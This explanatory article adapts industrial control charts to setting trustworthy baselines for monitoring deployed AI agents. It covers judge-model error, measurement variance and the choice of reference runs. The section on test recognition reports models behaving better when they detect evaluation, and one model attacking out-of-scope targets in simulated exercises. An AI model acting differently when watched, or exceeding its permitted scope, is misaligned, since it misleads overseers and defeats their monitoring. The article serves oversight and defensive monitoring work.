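# Establishing trustworthy behavioural baselines for monitoring deployed AI agents

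## What a behavioural baseline is and how control charts use it

A behavioural baseline is an estimate of how an AI agent behaves when nothing is wrong. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or edit a file, often over many steps. One task from start to finish is a run, and the record of its steps is the trace. To build a baseline, the agent's operator chooses a measure that can be taken from the traces, such as the number of tool calls. The operator then takes a set of past runs (the reference sample) from a chosen period (the reference period) and estimates how the measure varies. A monitor compares new runs with that estimate and raises an alarm when they differ too much from it.

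An alarm based on a behavioural baseline is only as reliable as that baseline. If an agent that usually makes six tool calls per run makes nine today, the operator cannot tell whether to worry without knowing how much the number ordinarily varies. And if the agent was already misbehaving during the reference period used to set the baseline, the baseline includes that misbehaviour, and more of the same will raise no alarm. Quality engineers have dealt with both problems in factories since the 1920s. Their main tool is the control chart, a plot of a measure over time with limits that trigger an alarm when a point crosses them.

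In a survey that the security firm Abnormal AI published in November 2026, 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for AI agents, according to *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026). *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that nearly half called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining these baselines, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. Only roughly one in seven fell in between, perhaps because respondents understood "baseline" quite differently. About half said they kept baselines for agents at all, against 76% for user sign-ins. A vendor commissioned the survey and respondents rated their own organisations, so the figures are better evidence that practitioners find the problem hard than of how many baselines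 are bad.

In an invented example, a company's customer-support agent completes 500 runs a day, and the company tracks two daily measures. The first is the average number of tool calls per run, usually about 6. The second is the share of runs that a checker flags because the agent acted outside its instructions, for instance by granting a refund above its limit. That share is usually about 2%, or ten runs a day.

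### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

Suppose the checker flags 8 runs on Monday, 13 on Tuesday and 9 on Wednesday. A control chart helps to decide whether Tuesday's higher count needs explaining. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. He separated two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is always present and comes from many small influences that nobody can usefully separate, such as which customers happened to write in or the randomness with which a language model chooses its words. Variation from an assignable cause has a specific reason that somebody could find, such as an edit to the agent's prompt on Tuesday morning. A process that shows only common-cause variation is "in control".

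Routine variation and variation with a specific cause call for different responses. An operator who looks for a specific cause behind routine variation wastes time and may well change something that was working, while one who ignores a real cause lets it continue.

A control chart gives a rule for deciding. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, writes Shewhart's general form like this, where *w* is whatever the operator plots, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

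$$\text{upper limit} = \mu_w + k\sigma_w, \qquad \text{lower limit} = \mu_w - k\sigma_w$$

By convention *k* is 3, which is why the limits are called "three-sigma limits". Shewhart justified the choice with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that no more than 1/k² of the values from any distribution lie more than *k* standard deviations from the mean. For *k* = 3 that is one in nine, or about 11%. If the values follow a normal distribution, the figure is only 0.27%. The actual figure for a given chart depends on the shape of the data. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) think the normal assumption is inappropriate for a first look at past data, though sometimes useful later as an approximation. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls a false-alarm risk of two or three in a thousand "purely arbitrary", because the choice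 depends on how much risk of a pointless search management will accept.

For the share of flagged runs, the limits follow from the binomial distribution, which describes how many "yes" results turn up in a fixed number of independent trials. The standard deviation of a daily share (its standard error) depends only on the average share and the number of runs:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500}} \approx 0.0063$$

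That is 0.63 percentage points. Three of these on either side of 2% put the limits at about 0.1% and 3.9%, so the chart gives an alarm on a day with 20 or more flagged runs, or with none. Tuesday's 13 flagged runs are well within the limits.

Counts this small do not follow the normal curve closely, so the false alarm rates differ from those normal theory predicts. Under the binomial distribution, an ordinary day has about a 0.31% chance of 20 or more flagged runs, more than twice what normal theory predicts for the upper side, and only about a 0.004% chance of none. The chart therefore gives somewhat too many false alarms for rises and is nearly useless for detecting falls. If the share halved to 1%, a day with no flagged runs would still occur only about once every 150 days. Falls matter to an operator because a broken checker is one likely cause of a sudden drop in flagged runs. For skewed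 data, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise placing the limits at chosen percentiles of the actual distribution instead of at three sigma.

The calculation also assumes that every run has the same 2% chance of a flag, independently of the others. It treats the 2% as exact, but in practice that figure is an estimate, and a small reference sample makes it less precise. For the tool-call chart, the operator also has to estimate from the reference sample how much the daily figure varies around 6, because the average does not determine the spread.

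### How long until an alarm

Engineers judge a control chart by its average run length, the average number of points plotted until an alarm. (A "run" here is a series of points on the chart, not a run of the agent.) The average run length should be long while the process is in control and short after a change. If each point independently has the same probability *p* of falling outside the limits, the average run length is 1/*p*. For normal data and three-sigma limits, that is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points.

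With one point a day, an average of 370 points between false alarms means about one false alarm a year, which most teams could accept. If the same measure is plotted every hour, false alarms come about every fifteen days on average. The gaps between them vary widely, and even the daily chart has roughly a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in its first hundred days. Researchers mostly compare charts at an in-control average run length of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues want practitioners to choose the figure based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in their own application. The support agent's chart of flagged runs, which has a slightly heavy upper tail, averages about 315 days between false alarms.

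The delay before the chart detects a real change depends on the size of the change. If the share of flagged runs doubles to 4%, the chart gives an alarm after about two days on average. If it rises to 3%, the average wait is about eight days. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the daily average of tool calls rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean instead of three. The chance of crossing it on any day is then 0.02275, and the average wait is 44 days.

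Two other charts shorten that wait by accumulating evidence from several points. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up how far each point exceeds the mean, less a small allowance *k*, and starts again from zero whenever the total would go negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*. The usual rule of thumb is to set *k* at half the shift the operator wants to detect and *h* at four or five standard deviations.

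The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots a running average in which each new point gets a weight λ and older points count for less and less:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

Common values of λ are between 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging smooths out noise, so the limits can be closer to the centre line, at 42% of the ordinary distance when λ is 0.3.

NIST lists average run lengths for the Shewhart chart and for CUSUM charts with *k* = 0.5, in standard deviations of the plotted value:

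| Shift in the mean | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 371 | 336 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figures in the first row are not directly comparable, because the CUSUM chart detects only rises while the Shewhart chart has limits on both sides. Adding a second CUSUM to detect falls halves the CUSUM in-control figures, to about 168 and 465. Even so, the pair with *h* = 5 has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a one-sigma shift in about ten points instead of 44.

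At three sigma the advantage is gone, and the Shewhart chart is usually the better choice for detecting a single abnormal day after which the process returns to normal. An agent could plausibly show both brief spikes and small, lasting shifts. A faulty refund tool might produce forty flagged runs on one day and none the next, while a change in how the agent interprets its instructions could add three a day for months. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside one of the other two. An alternative that looks simpler is to add pattern rules to the Shewhart chart, such as an alarm for eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. However, the classic set of pattern rules, known as the Western Electric rules, cuts the in-control average run length from 371 points to about 92.

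### "In control" means stable

A process is "in control" when it is statistically predictable, even if it performs badly. Mistaking predictability for good performance is more dangerous with an AI agent than in a workshop. The support agent in the example is in control, although it acts outside its instructions in about ten runs every day. If it had done so in 30% of runs throughout the reference period, the same formula would have put the limits at roughly 24% and 36%, and the chart would signal no problem as long as the agent kept misbehaving at that rate.

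Engineers therefore keep control limits, which are calculated from the data and show how the process ordinarily behaves, separate from specification limits, which someone sets by deciding what is acceptable. If the company decided to tolerate no more than 0.5% of runs outside instructions, its agent would be stable but unacceptable, and charting would not make it comply. Stability would still be useful because, according to NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?*, a process must be stable before anyone can move its average to a target or reduce its overall variation.

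Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues point out in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* that a process can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. The support agent could keep making six tool calls per run after it stopped looking up orders and started reading customers' payment records, and a chart of tool calls per run would not show the change. The plotted measure itself can also change without any single day crossing the limits and triggering an alarm. If 25 days in a row lie above the centre line and the next five lie below it, something has probably changed.

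### Four phases of work

Most of the work in using a control chart comes before and after the part people picture. Zwetsloot and colleagues divide this work into four phases.

In **Phase 0**, the operator decides what to measure, how often to plot it and which records to use, and tests whether the measurement is reliable. Existing records usually need filtering first. In one project on worker fatigue, researchers had to remove every wearable-sensor reading that did not come from walking before they could analyse workers' gait. A support agent's logs also contain records that need removing, such as developers' test runs. Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, described statistical quality control as "90% engineering and 10% statistics", and much of that engineering happens in Phase 0.

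In **Phase I**, the operator studies past data to set the baseline. The operator puts the reference sample in time order, looks for outliers and shifts, tries to find their causes, and removes data affected by an assignable cause. It makes sense to fit a distribution and calculate limits only after this is done. Judging whether the process was stable requires a model of it, but a model fitted to unstable data is of little use, so in practice the operator repeats these steps several times. Removing too much data is also a mistake, because discarding valid but unusual days biases the estimates. Shewhart wrote in 1939 that in most practical cases "the most difficult job of all is to choose the sample".

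The average run length does not apply in Phase I because the data are a fixed set. Analysts instead use the probability that a stable data set produces at least one false alarm. For sixty normally distributed daily values and three-sigma limits with known parameters, that probability is about 15%, so a single point outside the limits in a two-month reference period is weak evidence of trouble.

**Phase II** is live monitoring. New points go on the chart as they arrive, and the operator should have written down beforehand what to do after an alarm. For an agent, the plan might be to read the flagged traces, require human approval for refunds, or switch the agent off. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that many modern processes cannot simply be stopped, so the average run length is not enough to judge a chart. The share of real problems it catches while the process continues also matters.

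In **Phase III**, the operator maintains the baseline. At intervals, the operator uses recent data that raised no alarm to check whether the baseline still fits, and returns to Phase I or even Phase 0 if it does not. An increase in false alarms is one reason to check. Zwetsloot and colleagues leave open how often to check and which data to include in an update.

Academic research has focused mainly on Phase II. Most of that research assumes that the engineer already knows the in-control distribution or has a clean reference sample from which to estimate it. For someone with a new agent and three weeks of logs, getting either one is the hard part.

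### How an agent differs from a machine tool

A lathe can do the same job every day, but an agent's tasks are open-ended. Customers bring whatever problem they have, and the agent picks steps that nobody specified, so a long run with many tool calls may be odd behaviour or just a complicated complaint. A daily average omits the context that, according to Pogorelec, security teams may need to assess an action: what the agent's task was, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment.

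Some agents also have memory. What such an agent stores on Monday can affect how it handles a hundred customers on Tuesday, in which case Tuesday's 500 runs are not independent trials. The binomial limits of 0.1% and 3.9% would then be too narrow, perhaps by a lot.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control. It proposes scoring each interaction, estimating how the score behaves in a reference period, and setting the alarm threshold to limit false alarms under those conditions. The paper reports no experiments, but it gives a useful list of what can change after deployment: the prompts, the users, the documents that the system retrieves, its tools, its rules for refusing requests, and the model itself. A factory normally knows when it has fitted a new part to a machine, but a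 company that rents its model from a provider may learn of an update from its own control chart.

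## Choosing what to measure and testing the measurement

The support company charts tool calls per run and the share of runs that a checker flags. Zwetsloot and colleagues want managers, developers and the people who run the process daily to help choose the measures. For an agent, the company could sensibly start by listing the changes it would most regret missing. Each candidate measure can reveal some of these changes.

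| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from traces (tool calls, errors, cost, escalations to a person) | Loops, broken tools, an agent that gives up sooner | Harmful runs of ordinary length | Almost free on every run; varies widely with the task |
| Distribution of action types | A new tool in use, a skipped check | The usual tool with a wrong argument | Almost free; rare actions need many runs |
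| Flags from a judge model or a human reviewer | Breaches of the agent's instructions | Whatever the reviewer's own instructions leave out | A model call or minutes of a person's time per run; adds the reviewer's errors |
| Answers to a probe set (fixed test tasks, repeated) | Changes in the agent, because the tasks stay the same | Behaviour on any other task | Extra agent runs; noise from run to run only |

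Operators tend to begin with measures that are easy to collect, such as latency and error rate. AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* calls these two "necessary but not sufficient" and adds tool selection, escalation rate and the number of reasoning steps.

Some parts of a trace vary much less between runs than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Each pair of runs of a task was scored by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from one. The average score was 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments passed to the tools overlapped less, at 0.69, and the final messages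 matched word for word in under 5% of cases. A chart of tool sequences would therefore be much less noisy than a chart of wording.

Models also succeeded more often on tasks where they used consistent tool sequences, getting 90.2% of runs right, against 61.2% on tasks where they did not. The consistency of arguments had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That may hold for search phrases and date formats, but a refund of $30 and a refund of $3,000 use the same tool and differ only in an argument, so a company worried about refunds should chart the amounts.

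### Convenient measures that stay flat

A measure can be stable while the behaviour of concern gets worse. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations of several turns to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate passed or failed each conversation. In one batch of 100 it failed none, so a control chart of gate failures would have shown a flat line at zero, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Typical faults in the study included items the customer never ordered and orders that went through without a clear confirmation.

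The gate did not measure quality. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, a judge model noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about confirmations and carts under "brand voice", and the gate ignored the form. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent returned no response. A chart of these results would have moved a lot, but only because of outages.

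An operator can check for this before building any baseline by computing the candidate measure on a few runs known to be bad, either from past incidents or created for the test. If the bad runs score about the same as ordinary ones, collecting more reference data will not help the measure tell them apart.

### Process variance and measurement variance

Once the operator has a measure that responds to the right behaviour, the next task is to find out how much of its variation comes from the measuring. Quality engineers call this measurement system analysis. In the simplest model, which Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, set out, the recorded value *Y* is the true value *X* plus an independent error *E*, so the variances add:

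$$\sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_E^2, \qquad \sigma_E^2 = \sigma_{\text{repeatability}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{reproducibility}}^2$$

Repeatability is the spread in results when one person repeatedly measures the same part with the same gauge. Reproducibility is the extra spread between people, including their disagreements over particular parts. To estimate both, engineers have several people measure the same set of parts several times each. For a judge model, stored traces replace the parts, and different judges or differently worded instructions replace the people. A tool-call count doesn't need this study if the logging works, because counting the same trace twice gives the same number.

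Measurement error makes a real change look smaller. If the process mean shifts by δ process standard deviations, and the operator averages *r* independent measurements of each item, the shift on the chart is

$$\delta_{\text{chart}} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_E^2/(r\,\sigma_X^2)}}$$

Suppose the support company also charts a daily quality score from a judge, and the judge's errors contribute as much variance as the agent's behaviour does. A shift of one standard deviation in behaviour then appears as a shift of 0.71 standard deviations on the chart, and the average wait for an alarm on a three-sigma chart rises from 44 days to about 91. Scoring everything four times and averaging the scores would cut the wait to about 57 days. But averaging reduces only independent error. Jiang and Yang point out that it does not correct drift or a bias that all the repeats share. They add that production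 measurements alone generally cannot show whether the process or the measuring instrument has changed.

### How much agents vary on identical prompts

Part of the process variance is the model's own randomness, which operators can measure by sending it the same prompt many times. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the result was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. A model that never varied would score 0.03 to 0.05, so llama3.1-8b came fairly close. At temperature 0.7, both models scored 0.99, so almost every answer was different. Both models are small and old, and the measure counts a harmless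 paraphrase as a different answer.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why temperature 0 does not make a hosted model repeatable. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on load, and a different batch size changes the rounding in the arithmetic. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 distinct answers.

For agents, the better evidence is on task completion. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of software problems. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass through the set they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by their power analysis, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 passes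 through the 500 problems and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. A deployed agent's tasks also change every day, so its baseline has to allow for more variation than these runs showed.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, roughly separates variation in an agent's behaviour from variation in the measurement. Across five repeats of one agent, the quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Formal checks of task completion accounted for 60.5% of the variance, so most of it came from the agent rather than from judge scores. The variation was concentrated in 16 of the 32 test cases, which passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 always passed and one always failed.

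### How far to trust a judge model

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median question had a rate of only 4% to 6%, but more than a quarter of questions exceeded 20%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes this a hard test. Verdicts should be steadier on clear violations but may not be on borderline ones. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that even the most consistent judge it tested on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged chatbot answers, gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 61.3% of cases.

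Reproducibility is worse. Yagubyan's two judges agreed with each other on 76% of questions, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases he tested. An operator who tidies up a judge's prompt is therefore, in effect, using a different measure.

A judge can also be very repeatable and still wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, including the leading models of April 2026. Two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts on every repeat but strongly favoured the answer in one position when choosing between two. A checker that reads one trace at a time can't have this position bias, but it could just as consistently flag every long run.

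For the same reason, repeated votes from one judge help less than one might expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated scorings of the same item at 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging five scores leaves 76% of the error variance, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Using five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the study's weakest judge from 46.3% to 48.2%.

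Agreement with people is the usual evidence that a judge is valid, and the raw percentage flatters it. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement with people (excluding comparisons that people called a tie) corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Raw agreement is uninformative when violations are rare. If 0.5% of runs break the rules, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

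Agreement between people also sets a limit. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge scored well below the human level on one data set (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.92) and slightly above it on another (0.62 against 0.56), because the people there disagreed so much. A good result on one kind of material also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The support company therefore has to test its judge on its own traces.

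A newer judge is not necessarily a better one. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges and found no reliable improvement from any release to the next. Changing the judge can still shift the scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate an unannounced update, and average scores for the same answers rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the original judge to be stricter lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on one data set and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the other.

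### What judge errors do to a reported rate

Take the support agent's 2% of flagged runs, and suppose that only 0.5% of runs are real violations. The judge catches 80% of violations (its sensitivity, *s*) and wrongly flags 1.6% of good runs (its false-flag rate, *f*). In a day's 500 runs there are 2.5 violations on average, of which it catches 2. It also flags about 8 of the 497.5 good runs. That makes ten flags, eight of them false. In general, with a true rate θ, the reported rate *p* is

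$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Three changes show how unequally the terms count.

| Change | True rate | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 80% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Judge flags more good runs | 0.5% | 80% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Violations double | 1.0% | 80% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Judge misses more violations | 0.5% | 60% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

A one-point rise in the judge's false-flag rate applies to the 99.5% of runs without violations, so it raises the reported rate by nearly a full point. With the chart's alarm set at 20 flagged runs a day, this rise triggers an alarm after eight or nine days on average, while the doubling of real violations takes about 53 days to trigger one. If the judge starts missing twice as many violations, the reported rate falls by a tenth of a point, which nobody would notice.

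With the same numbers, the variance of a single run's flag is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0195. Real differences between runs account for (*s* − *f*)²θ(1 − θ), or 0.0031, of this. So if runs are independent, about 84% of the ordinary day-to-day variance in this chart comes from the judge's errors and 16% from the agent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of what users saw. If 0.1% of views break a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, roughly half of its flags are false. Pinterest's team therefore tunes the model's prompt to reduce false flags first, while keeping its catch rate above a minimum, and treats any sudden rise in the reported rate as suspect until someone has checked it.

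### Keeping judge changes off the chart

The easiest precaution is to pin the judge by requesting a fixed model version and keeping its prompt, its temperature and the code that reads its replies unchanged. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, when the program could not read a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it kept no record of how often this happened. A checker that counts unreadable replies as "no violation" would make a formatting problem look like better behaviour. Dobi and colleagues store the model, prompt and policy versions with every day's labels. Pinning works only while the provider keeps serving that version, so the company will have to change judges at some point.

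To detect a change in the judge, Li keeps a set of human-labelled items and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items and their labels stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the judge swapped after item 300. With 200 stored items and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the swap in all 60 trials on one data set and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 stored items and one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the swap in 4 of 60 trials on each.

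How the operator tests the gap matters as much. Li describes the usual practice as a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every new score. This practice gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. His alternative is a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied, for each rescored item, by a factor that exceeds 1 when the gap has moved and averages 1 when it has not. If the gap has not moved, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the operator checks it.

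If the main chart and the stored set both give alarms, Li attributes them to a change in the judge unless the stored set's alarm comes much later. With a stricter judge and a tolerance of 300 items, that rule was right in 110 of 120 trials on the harder data set. With too few stored items, a change in the judge can be wrongly blamed on the agent, which is worse than missing the change. This happened with the small stored set in 48 of 60 trials in another test.

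The stored set has to be even larger when violations are rare. Among 200 good runs, the support company's judge would wrongly flag about three before its false-flag rate rose and five afterwards, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Among 2,000, it would wrongly flag 32 before and 52 afterwards. The set also needs violations collected on purpose, since 200 runs chosen at random contain about one. After an alarm, Dobi and colleagues have the judge label the same sample again and send the most influential detections to experts. The company could also have the judge rescore a week of runs from the reference period. If it now flags 3% of those as well, the judge has changed.

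Another remedy is to correct the reported rate. Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

For the support agent, this gives (1.99% − 1.6%) / 0.784, or 0.5%, as it should. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate, and here it is eight tenths. The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are. If the judge's false-flag rate has risen to 2.6% and the company still uses 1.6%, the corrected rate comes out at 1.8%, and violations appear to have more than tripled when only the judge has changed.

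Those error rates come from a limited number of labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a rate of 3.2%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. When the reported rate is below the false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the study sets to zero. The support company would have to do that on more than one day in five, so it should correct weekly or monthly totals rather than daily ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, and that reusing the error rates for a different model assumes the judge makes the same errors on that model's output. A new version of the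 agent could therefore change the judge's false-flag rate even if the judge stays the same. A stored set of old runs would not reveal that change, so the company also has to label some fresh runs.

When the judge flags ten runs a day, a person can read them all. The company would then chart confirmed violations, about two a day. If the judge started flagging more good runs, the reader would have more work but the chart would not change. Missed violations would still take much more reading to find. The judge misses about one every two days, among 490 unflagged runs a day, so someone who read 50 of those runs daily would find one roughly every three weeks.

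## Choosing where the reference runs come from

Even a good measure needs well-chosen reference runs. Shewhart called choosing the sample the most difficult job of all. Jones-Farmer and colleagues quote his warning that anyone who chooses it without regard to the assignable causes present will get limits "subject to a huge error". A large archive of past data does not remove the difficulty, because it is often hard to tell which part was in control.

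For an AI agent, the reference runs must also come from the conditions in which the monitor will work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and gives a version of this condition that applies well outside the military. Test evidence supports a claim about the system in use only as far as the tested version, the conditions, the sampled situations and the measures match real operation. For the support agent, that means the same model, prompt and tools; real customers and a live order system; the usual range of complaints; and the same logging and judge. An operator can look for such runs in five places, but none fully meets these conditions.

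### Tests before release

Tests are the first runs an operator has. They are cheap and repeatable, and no customer suffers if the agent fails. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents against simulated customers. A batch of 100 runs takes under ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. During the tests, tools that depend on account data returned invented replies in the correct format. Nubank uses the simulation to screen candidates but decides what to deploy based on results with real customers.

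Tests make a poor baseline partly because their designers deliberately choose hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average production traffic. Suppose the support agent fails 10% of a hard test set and the company running it uses that figure as the baseline for its chart of flagged runs. With 500 runs a day, the chart's upper limit would be 14%, so the real share of flagged runs could rise from 2% to 8% without triggering an alarm.

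### When a model recognises a test

Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from deployment. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript looks more test-like to the model than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

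The gap was wider in OpenAI's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Most of the giveaways were simple formatting features, such as exam-style questions.

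A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a baseline only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, but showed it at a rate of roughly 8% once researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic also chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's awareness of the test made them unrepresentative (quoted in Willison, 2025). However, Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour for the later Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks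 about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

The effect on a baseline is easy to write down. If the agent recognises a share *q* of the tests, and breaks its instructions at different rates in the tests it recognises and those it does not, then

$$r_{\text{tests}} = q\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Confirmed violations on the chart average two a day in production. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten, breaks no rules in those, and behaves in the rest as it does with customers, the tests give a baseline of 0.2 violations per 500 runs, and three-sigma limits put the alarm at two or more. After release, the chart would give an alarm on about six days in ten. The agent would seem to have got worse on the day it went live, although its behaviour towards customers had not changed. If the next version recognised 95% of the tests, the baseline would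 halve, and an operator comparing the two versions would see an improvement even if customers were treated exactly as before.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions have no consequences. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated security exercises. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet say how much this influenced the attacks.

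An operator cannot correct for any of this by measuring *q*, because the available measurements are too far apart. Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test gives a minimum, since models do not always put their awareness into words, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, this minimum was between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs. Asking the model directly gives something closer to a maximum, which was nearly 100% for the same tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to models' internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. A company that rents its model through an API has no access to that activity.

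The problem is not shrinking. The research group Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of test runs at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Operators should therefore not base alarm limits on such rates.

### Replay of recorded production tasks

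Replay starts from real tasks. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. A grader then counted misbehaviour in those responses. The support company could do the same with last month's complaints before it changes models.

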